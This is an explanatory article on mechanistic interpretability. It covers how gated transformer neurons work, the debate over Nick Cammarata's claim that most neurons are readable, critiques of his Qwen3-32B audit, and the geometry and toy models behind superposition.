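# Is the obstacle to understanding neural networks their scale or the nature of their components?

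## Neurons, features and what would count as understanding

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the network does its task well. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedures that the trained network carries out. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), they almost never understand those procedures either. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. In much of this work, researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are right.

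This only works if each part can be understood on its own. The obvious candidates are the network's neurons, but for several years most researchers held that the neurons of language models can't be understood individually. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. The essay drew replies within weeks and reopened an old question about whether networks are hard to understand because they are so large or because of what they consist of.

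### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The simplest common function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The weights act as a template, so the sum is larger when the input matches them better, and below a threshold the neuron outputs zero. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

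Current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP layer works on each position separately, and the neurons are in its middle.

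The residual stream, a running vector at each token position, connects the layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last block, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Most of a transformer's weights, about two thirds in the standard design of 2021, are in the MLP layers, so an account that omits the neurons leaves out most of the model. The counts in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) imply that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has about 1.3 million neurons. That model has 27 billion weights and is small compared with the leading commercial systems.

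### The gated neuron and its two poles

An important complication with the neurons of current models is that the MLP layer multiplies two weighted sums together where it previously used one. Noam Shazeer proposed this change in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The best-known version is SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. Gemma uses a close relative.

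Each such neuron has three weight vectors, all of the same length as the residual stream: a gate vector *g*, an "up" vector *u* and an output vector *w*. If *x* is the input from the stream, the neuron computes

activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

and adds to the stream

activation × *w*

The dot stands for a weighted sum, which is the total of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)). It is nearly equal to *z* for large positive *z* and nearly zero for large negative *z*. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The output of the whole MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models with gated neurons, gives this sum explicitly in its equations.

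Training fixes *w*. Whatever the input, a given neuron can only ever add more or less of the same vector, or subtract it.

Some numbers show how the sign comes about. Suppose the gate sum *g* · *x* is 3, so that SiLU gives about 2.86. If the up sum *u* · *x* is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the up sum is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the stream exactly the opposite way. Now suppose the gate sum is −3. SiLU gives about −0.14, and the same two up sums produce activations of only −0.28 and 0.28. So the gate mostly settles whether the neuron does anything, and the up sum settles in which direction. (Weak activations are harder to read. A slightly positive one may come from a barely open gate and a positive up sum, or from a closed gate and a negative one.)

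A neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations therefore occur on different inputs and have opposite effects. Researchers explain them separately and call each sign a pole of the neuron. A ReLU neuron has only one pole because its activation never falls below zero.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 raises the score of the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds −*w*. Anyone who collected only the texts with the highest positive activations would have missed what this neuron does.

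### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as text being in French or an image containing a curve. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three more precise definitions and were not fully satisfied with any. The first, any function of the input, is too loose, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow, because a model that predicts how proteins fold may represent some chemical structure that no chemist has described. The researchers settled for the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. The problem persists, because whether a neuron mixes two features depends on what counts as a feature.

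Researchers usually suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction. A layer's *n* activations are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of ratios among the activations. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. When several features are present, their directions add up, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

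Researchers disagree about how far this picture holds. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how much of the vector was added to the model's activations. If each direction represented one feature and length represented its intensity, adding more of the vector should have strengthened the same effect instead of changing the task.

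A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found a clear case in small transformers with only attention layers. At each position, a head in one layer attends to the previous token and records which token it was. An "induction head" in a later layer uses that record to find an earlier place where the current token appeared, and predicts that the token that followed it there will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned a Mrs Plumb, the next "Mrs" makes "Plumb" likely. A researcher who studied the induction head alone would see where it attends but not how it finds that position, which depends on the earlier head.

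A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. One well-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, the error that one feature introduces when another is read.

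People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, which confuses an observation with a theory about its cause. A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. The word "seemingly" matters because, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, responses that look unrelated at first may share a regularity that researchers can see only once they know what computation the responses serve.

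### Why anyone looks at single neurons

If features are directions, single neurons deserve special attention only if something sets their directions apart from the infinitely many others in a layer. In the residual stream, at least in theory, nothing does. One could describe every vector in the stream using a rotated set of axes, and rotate all the matrices that connect to it to match. The numbers in the stream and the matrices would change, but the model would behave exactly as before. Because the architecture favours no particular set of axes, researchers say the stream has no privileged basis.

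The middle of an MLP layer is different, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. If two ReLU neurons have sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the layer's computation depends on the neuron axes. Gated neurons have the same property, since each gate multiplies only its own up sum.

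This encourages features to line up with neurons during training, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. It also gives researchers a reason to describe a network's activity by its own neurons, or in the "neuron basis". In 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had little success in understanding MLP neurons, except for those about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They had thought there were good grounds for optimism because, besides the nonlinearity, an MLP layer typically had four times as many neurons as the stream had dimensions, and information could bypass the neurons.

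The theory also holds only approximately for the residual stream. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates in trained models stand out, though the theory predicts that none should. The researchers tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each dimension. They ruled out layer normalization and rounding error as causes.

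### The question, and three things "understanding" can mean

If neurons are simple, a model with a million of them is very large but made of parts that people can understand. Researchers would still have to catalogue the parts and trace how they connect, which may be an enormous job, but they can start now and automate much of it. If neurons are not simple, a complete catalogue would hold a million entries that each describe a jumble. Researchers would first have to find better parts, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a model's activations in terms of a long list of learned features. For Cammarata, the practical question is whether to run experiments on the network itself or on a reconstruction of it.

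People who argue about this often mean different things by "understanding", and evidence for one kind of understanding is not automatically evidence for another.

The most modest kind of understanding is a short, true description of what a single neuron does. The description has to cover both what makes the neuron fire and what it then adds to the residual stream. For the "John" neuron, an existing automated description of the texts that activate it did not mention John.

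Predicting when a neuron will fire is more demanding than describing what it responds to. The description "fires on legal text" might be true of every passage that activates a neuron and still not help anyone work out which words will activate it, or how strongly. Tigges and colleagues treat this as a separate way their attempt to understand neurons could have failed, since each neuron might have had an identifiable role but no description precise enough to predict its activations. Predicting a neuron's effects is more demanding still, because someone has to change the neuron or switch it off and see what happens to the output.

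Understanding can also mean explaining the whole model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding at this level as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. The forum user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants explanations to be tested on novel situations in particular, and suggests checking whether you learn more about what the model will do from the explanation than from reading the prompt. Good descriptions of parts may not be enough to explain the whole model. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

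So neurons may well be easy to describe, only roughly predictable, and of limited help in foreseeing what a model will do. The answer may also depend on the part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to be compressed into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs the compression far more. An example from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues illustrates this need. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons have to communicate through it with an equal number in the later layers.

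There are three main positions in the debate. On the simple-parts view, most neurons, or at least most poles, are readable as they stand, and the remaining difficulty is their number and their connections. On the superposition view, neurons mix unrelated concepts because the network represents more features than it has neurons, so researchers must separate the features before they can read anything. On the distributed view, a concept is a pattern over many units, each of which takes part in many concepts, so the meaning is lost when the units are read one at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the central idea of this view to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's work of 1986.

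## The view that networks are many simple parts

The simple-parts view goes back to *Zoom In*, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published in 2020. They compared their field to biology after the invention of the microscope, when researchers could first see that tissue consists of cells. In 1839 Theodor Schwann had turned such observations into a short list of claims about cells, and Olah and colleagues drew up a similar list for neural networks. They claimed that features are the basic units, that weights join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Researchers, in their view, could study all of this as rigorously as biologists study cells. They admitted that their claims were speculative, and noted that Schwann had been badly wrong in claiming that cells form the way crystals do.

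They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it works as a small detector that slides across the picture. Some of these detectors are easy to understand. One neuron in the middle of the network responds to cars, and its incoming weights show how. Its activation rises when there are windows in the upper part of its field of view or wheels in the lower part, and falls when there are wheels at the top.

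### Two examples that didn't fit

The best-known exception was the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, in a later layer. The original description, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also mentions cat legs. If neurons are like cells, one that responds to both cats and cars is strange.

The other exception was more worrying because training seemed to have favored it. Olah and colleagues expected to find more car neurons in the layer after the car neuron, but the car neuron connected strongly to a set of neurons that seemed to respond mainly to dogs. The network had already learned a clean car detector and then, apparently, mixed it into neurons for something else.

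They called this superposition and suggested a reason for it. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot in a photograph, so a network could represent both with the same neurons and separate them again later. Suppose that three neurons each output 1 for a different kind of dog, and that all three output 1 for a car. A neuron in the next layer could add up the three outputs, subtract 1.5 and apply ReLU. It would output 0 for one dog and 1.5 for a car, recovering the car signal even though no neuron in the previous layer was dedicated to cars. The scheme fails when all three kinds of dog appear together, but if that almost never happens, the network loses little.

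If networks do this routinely, a list of what each neuron responds to is of little use, because no single entry identifies the car. This example and the cat-and-car neuron persuaded much of the field, including Cammarata, that researchers would have to untangle networks before they could understand them.

### A V shape and a pose

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdraws both examples and blames much of the mistake on the tools of the time. To find out what a neuron responded to, researchers often used an algorithm that started from noise and altered the image step by step to maximize the neuron's activation. According to the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), the training data contained so many cats and dogs that the algorithm could increase the activation by adding whiskers and fur, even when the neuron's main function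 had nothing to do with animals. Researchers saw the fur and concluded they had found an animal neuron.

Cammarata's group changed the algorithm to stay close to the way real images activate the network. They looked at what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it. (InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the suppression appears in the sum that goes into the ReLU function but not in the neuron's output.) On this evidence, neuron 4e:55 responds to V shapes. The pointed face of a fox excites it, and so do jets of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped sprays from a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

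For the car and the dogs, the group used automated agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to a pose in which an object faces the camera head-on and its left and right sides match. Many dogs and cars in photographs appear this way, which is why the car neuron connects to these neurons.

This rereading is strongest on the next layer. Superposition requires a later neuron that picks out the car from the combined pattern, using weights like those in the example above. According to Cammarata, no neuron in InceptionV1 reads that combination. He adds that this circuit was "the only one I ever saw", and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second one of the right shape.

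According to 雷峰网, the signal from the pose neurons continues into both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs, so the later car circuit makes some use of neurons that also respond to dogs. Cammarata's claim must be that the car circuit uses these neurons for information about pose and gets the information that the object is a car from elsewhere. Other researchers can check this claim because it concerns particular weights in a public model.

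### How a neuron comes to have several meanings

Even with better tools, many neurons respond to things that don't obviously belong together. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern early in training, extends it to a closely related one, and then extends that one in the same way.

His shortest example is a neuron in a language model that began by detecting the letters "iy". It grew to also detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who looked at the neuron only after training and saw it fire on "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call it polysemantic, but the intermediate step, "diy", explains the connection.

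雷峰网 gives a longer chain from an image model, in which a neuron first responds to fields of yellow rapeseed. Its responses then branch out to other yellow things, round things, and whatever turns up in flower fields, including dogs. Eventually it responds to broccoli too. Cammarata first encountered the idea in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 study he worked on before he had watched neurons change during training. He has since watched them, and he reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

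Superposition and recursive generalization both put several meanings on one neuron, but for different reasons. Under superposition, meanings share a neuron because they don't interfere with one another, and many other groupings would work almost equally well. You can therefore infer almost nothing about a neuron's other meanings from the fact that it responds to cars. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning develops from an old one, so you can use the neuron's response to cars to work out where to look for the others.

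The two accounts also disagree about what happens when a network has too few neurons. If superposition is right, the network starts using the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata expects its neurons to become broader instead, so that one neuron covers all cars where a larger network has separate neurons for many kinds of car. He says he saw this when he retrained InceptionV1 at different sizes. On his account, adding neurons gives researchers more parts to study but makes each part more specific, which is why he can be optimistic about very large models.

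### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The simple-parts view most needs evidence from language models. Two projects from 2023 did a lot to turn researchers away from studying the neurons in these models. At Anthropic, a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

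Cammarata and his colleagues have audited Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. They estimate that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for other models, including mixture-of-experts models and Kimi K3, which has trillions of weights.

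Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and attaches several warnings to its figures, the most important about weak activations. A neuron that fires strongly on Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people around Trump. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Whether such a neuron counts as responding to one thing or several depends on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. The auditor also has to decide whether to measure strength against the neuron's own maximum or by percentile, and whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Cammarata doubts that a single standard suits all neurons.

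He would have preferred to give no overall score, but when he took it out of a draft, early reviewers felt lost without at least a rough number. When he looks only at strong activations in the sets of neurons he has examined more closely, about 97% are something other than an arbitrary mixture, but he describes those samples as relatively small.

The figures of 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and standards were all different, and the later figure counts poles where the earlier one counted whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and if a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, then about 81% of neurons have two such poles. A strict critic could say that even those neurons have two jobs each. Counting poles is reasonable for gated neurons, but it raises the score.

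Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, which makes about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If the auditors' estimate holds for the whole model, between 65,000 and 130,000 poles have no explanation yet. If an important behaviour depended on a few of those, a high average would offer little reassurance.

### Does the network use the thread that researchers find?

A sceptic can accept all these observations and still doubt the explanations. People are good at finding something in common between any two objects. A cat's face and the front of a car are both roughly V-shaped, but they are also both symmetrical, have two shiny round things near the top, and often face the camera. A researcher who looks for a shared feature will find one, whether or not the network's computation depends on it.

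The V-shape account is partly protected against this because it covers more than the cases that prompted it. It gives a reason to expect a fireboat's spray to excite the neuron and a ball to suppress it, while "cats and cars" does not. Images that have one candidate property without the other would be a better test, such as a cat's face with a round outline or a V that doesn't resemble any particular object. The account also needs to explain the cat legs from the original description. Two legs can form a V, but they can also form other shapes, and an account that can be adjusted to fit every case afterward doesn't predict much.

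This problem has misled researchers before. Among the reasons the field moved away from neurons, Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset. A neuron seems to have a clear meaning on one collection of texts and a different meaning on another.

Recursive generalization is even more open to this objection because it allows chains of associations. A few steps link rapeseed to broccoli, through yellow things, round things and plants, but that many steps could connect most pairs of nouns in a dictionary. If every such chain counts as "related", no neuron could count as an arbitrary mixture, and the claim that few neurons are arbitrary mixtures would be true whatever the neurons responded to.

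The order in which a neuron acquires its meanings can distinguish these explanations. If a neuron grows by extension, then "diy" should appear before "do it yourself" during training, and each new meaning should be closer to what the neuron already detects than a meaning taken from another neuron would be. Superposition gives no reason to expect either. Researchers can test this on many neurons at once using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Judges could rate how closely the old and new meanings in each pair are related, without knowing which pairs come from the same neuron. Cammarata's reports of watching neurons grow are the right kind of evidence, and this test would show how much of the pattern comes from the observer's interpretation.

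The audit has a similar weakness. Cammarata says that when his group examines a neuron's supposedly unrelated jobs in depth, they nearly always find a connection that the tool had missed. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several extra jobs until they noticed that it was often active just before "boat". The tool had used only the preceding text. This discovery about the neuron is real, but if auditors re-examine only the neurons that seem messy, their corrections can only raise the score. They would also need to search some of the seemingly clean neurons just as hard for a second job.

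Comparing neurons with randomly chosen directions in the same layer would also help. If auditors found one main job for most of those directions, the same result for neurons would mean little. Tigges and colleagues include random directions in their companion paper for this reason.

Even a thread that the network really uses may be of limited help. Nobody who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would have predicted that it also fires on "do it yourself". The history explains the neuron's behavior afterwards, which is one kind of understanding, but predicting when the neuron will fire requires first finding every kind of input it responds to.

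### From two image examples to language models

Even if Cammarata is right about both examples, superposition may still be right, especially about language models. The examples mattered because they were vivid and came early, but the theory soon had other support. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur in small artificial networks, and they wrote that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models in particular. A harder case than cats and cars is a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It's difficult to think of a feature of language that these have in common, the way a fox and a fireboat have a V shape in common.

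Cammarata's rereading does remove evidence that no toy model can replace. Toy models show only that superposition can happen, whereas the car circuit was supposed to show that it happens in the neurons of a real network. If it doesn't show that, people who believe superposition explains polysemantic neurons need another example from a trained network, including the later neuron that reads out the hidden feature. The lack of a published example slightly weakens their case, but it may only mean that few people have looked, since most of the field considered the matter settled after 2020.

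For language models, the simple-parts view therefore has to rest on direct evidence, such as the audit. Linsefors gives a separate argument that doesn't depend on image models. If features overlapped everywhere in a network, she argues, interference would add too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the compression saved. She also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. The MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons. One would expect more components than neurons if those layers had packed in many more features than they have neurons. She says this is her current belief about typical models and that she hasn't proved it.

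Even at Goodfire, the view also covers only part of a transformer. The company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He expects the residual stream and attention layers to need different tools, including methods that learn new components from the model's activations or weights.

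### The reception, and what Goodfire sells

The essay spread widely within days. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon called it an important moment in the history of science. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and collected less enthusiastic opinions, which appear in a summary of its reporting, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

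Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch, and said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts does not oppose the field. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written in August 2025 for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, noted that the number of success stories was rising fast. "Hunch" is close to Cammarata's own description of the essay as a working hypothesis, but it fits less well since Tigges and colleagues published their measurements in November. Potts's other complaint doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Even if the neurons are readable, the network has the same millions of interactions, and someone still has to work out their combined effect.

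Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) also reports his view that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. This is partly a dispute about which kind of understanding counts, since the audit supports describing poles more than it supports predicting what the model will do. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center made a related complaint about how little anyone understands of the best models.

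In reply, Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it remained open how much combinations of neurons matter. The last concession is important because the distributed view holds that meaning lies in those combinations. He still thinks his message offers hope to AI safety researchers, who have had little cause for optimism.

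Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because its interpretability products will be more attractive to customers if networks are readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This doesn't make the audit wrong, but it is a reason to want confirmation from people outside Goodfire. Qwen3-32B is open, so others can repeat the audit with their own thresholds. Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, have already provided some outside support. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

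## The view that neurons mix unrelated concepts

Without the car circuit, the case for superposition rests on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and on experiments with networks small enough for researchers to choose the features and check what happens to each one.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer of 10,000 neurons could represent at most 10,000 features.

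Many more directions fit in a space if they can overlap slightly instead of being exactly perpendicular. The usual measure of overlap is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. The chance that the overlap exceeds a limit ε, positive or negative, is at most 2e^(−*d*ε²/2). *N* random directions form about *N*²/2 pairs, so a set with no pair over the limit exists as long as *N* is below e^(*d*ε²/4). For 10,000 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, this bound is about 70 billion directions.

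The forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the same kind of count, which grows exponentially with *d*ε² and so depends heavily on the tolerance ε. With a tolerance of 0.05, the calculation above guarantees only about 500 directions, fewer than the 10,000 perpendicular ones.

A later layer detects a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. Because the directions overlap, every other active feature adds a small error. If *k* other features are active at strength 1 in random directions, the errors add up to roughly √(*k*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, 100 active features produce an error of about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. If 10,000 are active, the error is about as large as the signal.

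How much a network loses by mixing concepts in a neuron depends on how many features are active at once, and for most features of language that number is probably small. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers. These people presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens, so a neuron reserved for one of them would almost always be inactive.

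The degree of sparsity also limits how many features a network can represent. If each feature is active with a fixed probability *p*, adding features increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to conclude that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The ratio is at most 1/(*p* ln(1/*p*)), up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the limit for features active once in a thousand inputs is around 145 per dimension.

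### A network that has to choose

Whether a trained network makes use of this room is a separate question. To answer it, Elhage and colleagues built a network that squeezes *n* features into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover them. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the list to *h* = *Wx*, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

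*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *i* of *W*, *W*ᵢ, is the direction that the network assigns to feature *i*. The network therefore computes output *i* by summing (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)*x*ⱼ over all features *j*, adding a bias *b*ᵢ, and applying ReLU. Training minimizes the squared error between *x*′ and *x*, weighted by each feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the network represents the *m* most important features in perpendicular directions and leaves out the rest, because adding another feature would create at least as much error through interference as it would remove. With the ReLU, the result depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network again represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first by arranging less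 important features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

The smallest case, two features and one dimension, shows why. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, errors on the second count only a tenth as much, and the bias is zero. If the network ignores the second feature (*W* = [1, 0]), its average loss is *p*/30. If it stores the two as opposites (*W* = [1, −1]), it makes no error when only one is active, because ReLU turns the other output's negative input into zero. When both are active, they partly cancel, and both outputs fall short by the smaller of the two values, which gives an average loss of about 0.18*p*². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss whenever *p* is below about 0.18.

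At that point the best solution jumps from one set of weights to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing, and they found it in trained networks as well as in the formulas. But Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly in a comment published with the work, and found that some transitions are gradual.

With many features, the directions settle into regular shapes. The researchers calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

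*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values. Features in opposite pairs get 1/2 each, three features arranged as a triangle in a plane get 2/3, and four arranged as a tetrahedron in three dimensions get 3/4. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere spread out. The researchers suspected that the pattern was partly peculiar to their model.

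### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, the easiest of these shapes to check by hand, five equally important features share a plane, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. The overlap is cos 72° = 0.309 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 between features two steps apart.

If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, and the vectors have length 1, the five sums before the ReLU are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. ReLU removes the negative values, but the two values of 0.309 remain, so both neighbours of feature 1 appear to be weakly present. A negative bias can remove these values too. It also lowers the correct output, but the network can compensate with longer vectors. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, output 1 is 1 and the others are 0.

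The table gives the outputs with these numbers.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at full strength | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at half strength | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 at full strength | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 at full strength | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even when only one feature is active, the bias makes weak signals come out too weak or disappear. A trained network therefore uses a smaller bias, which lets some interference through. When two neighbouring features are active, both outputs are too high. The worst case is when the two active features are two steps apart, such as features 1 and 3, because they cancel each other and the network outputs feature 2, which isn't active.

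This is still worthwhile if the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues obtained the regular pentagon when each feature was active 5% of the time. At that rate, 77% of inputs contain no active feature, 20% contain one, and only about 2% contain two or more.

### What a single neuron would reveal

If the pentagon's two coordinates were neurons, feature 1 could lie along the first neuron's axis. With vectors of length 1, that neuron's activation would be 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. An activation of 0.309 could mean feature 2, feature 5, or a weak instance of feature 1. The second neuron's activation would distinguish these cases, but only for someone who already knew the five directions.

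The sharing isn't completely arbitrary. In further experiments by Elhage and colleagues, networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often occurred together, and opposite directions to features that never did. A neuron in superposition should therefore combine things that rarely occur together, such as Korean text and HTTP requests. Cammarata's recursive generalization predicts combinations of related things, like the *Titanic* and boats, which often appear in the same passage. Researchers could test these predictions by counting how often a neuron's different meanings occur together in ordinary text, without relying on anyone's opinion about whether two meanings are "related".

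### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several things even when the layer has more neurons than features, because the features may lie at an angle to the neuron axes. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a layer that multiplies two numbers, *x* and *y*. A natural method uses the identity *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, so some neurons respond to the sum and others to the difference. Someone who varied *x* and *y* separately would find neurons that respond to both, although the problem has only two quantities. Rotating the axes recovers clean features in such cases, but it cannot do so under superposition, because there are more features than axes.

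Chance can also produce mixed neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random weights at the start of training sometimes favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty on activity can keep those features on that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. The network could do without this kind of mixing, whereas superposition lets it represent features that would otherwise not fit.

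Some apparent mixtures may come from the researcher's categories. A commenter on the forum essay imagines someone who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. To that person, the direction looks polysemantic because its activation rises both with temperature and when two gases mix. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) describes a more ordinary confusion, in which the inputs that activate a neuron share a word with several senses. For example, a neuron that fires on both riverbanks and savings banks may be detecting the word "bank".

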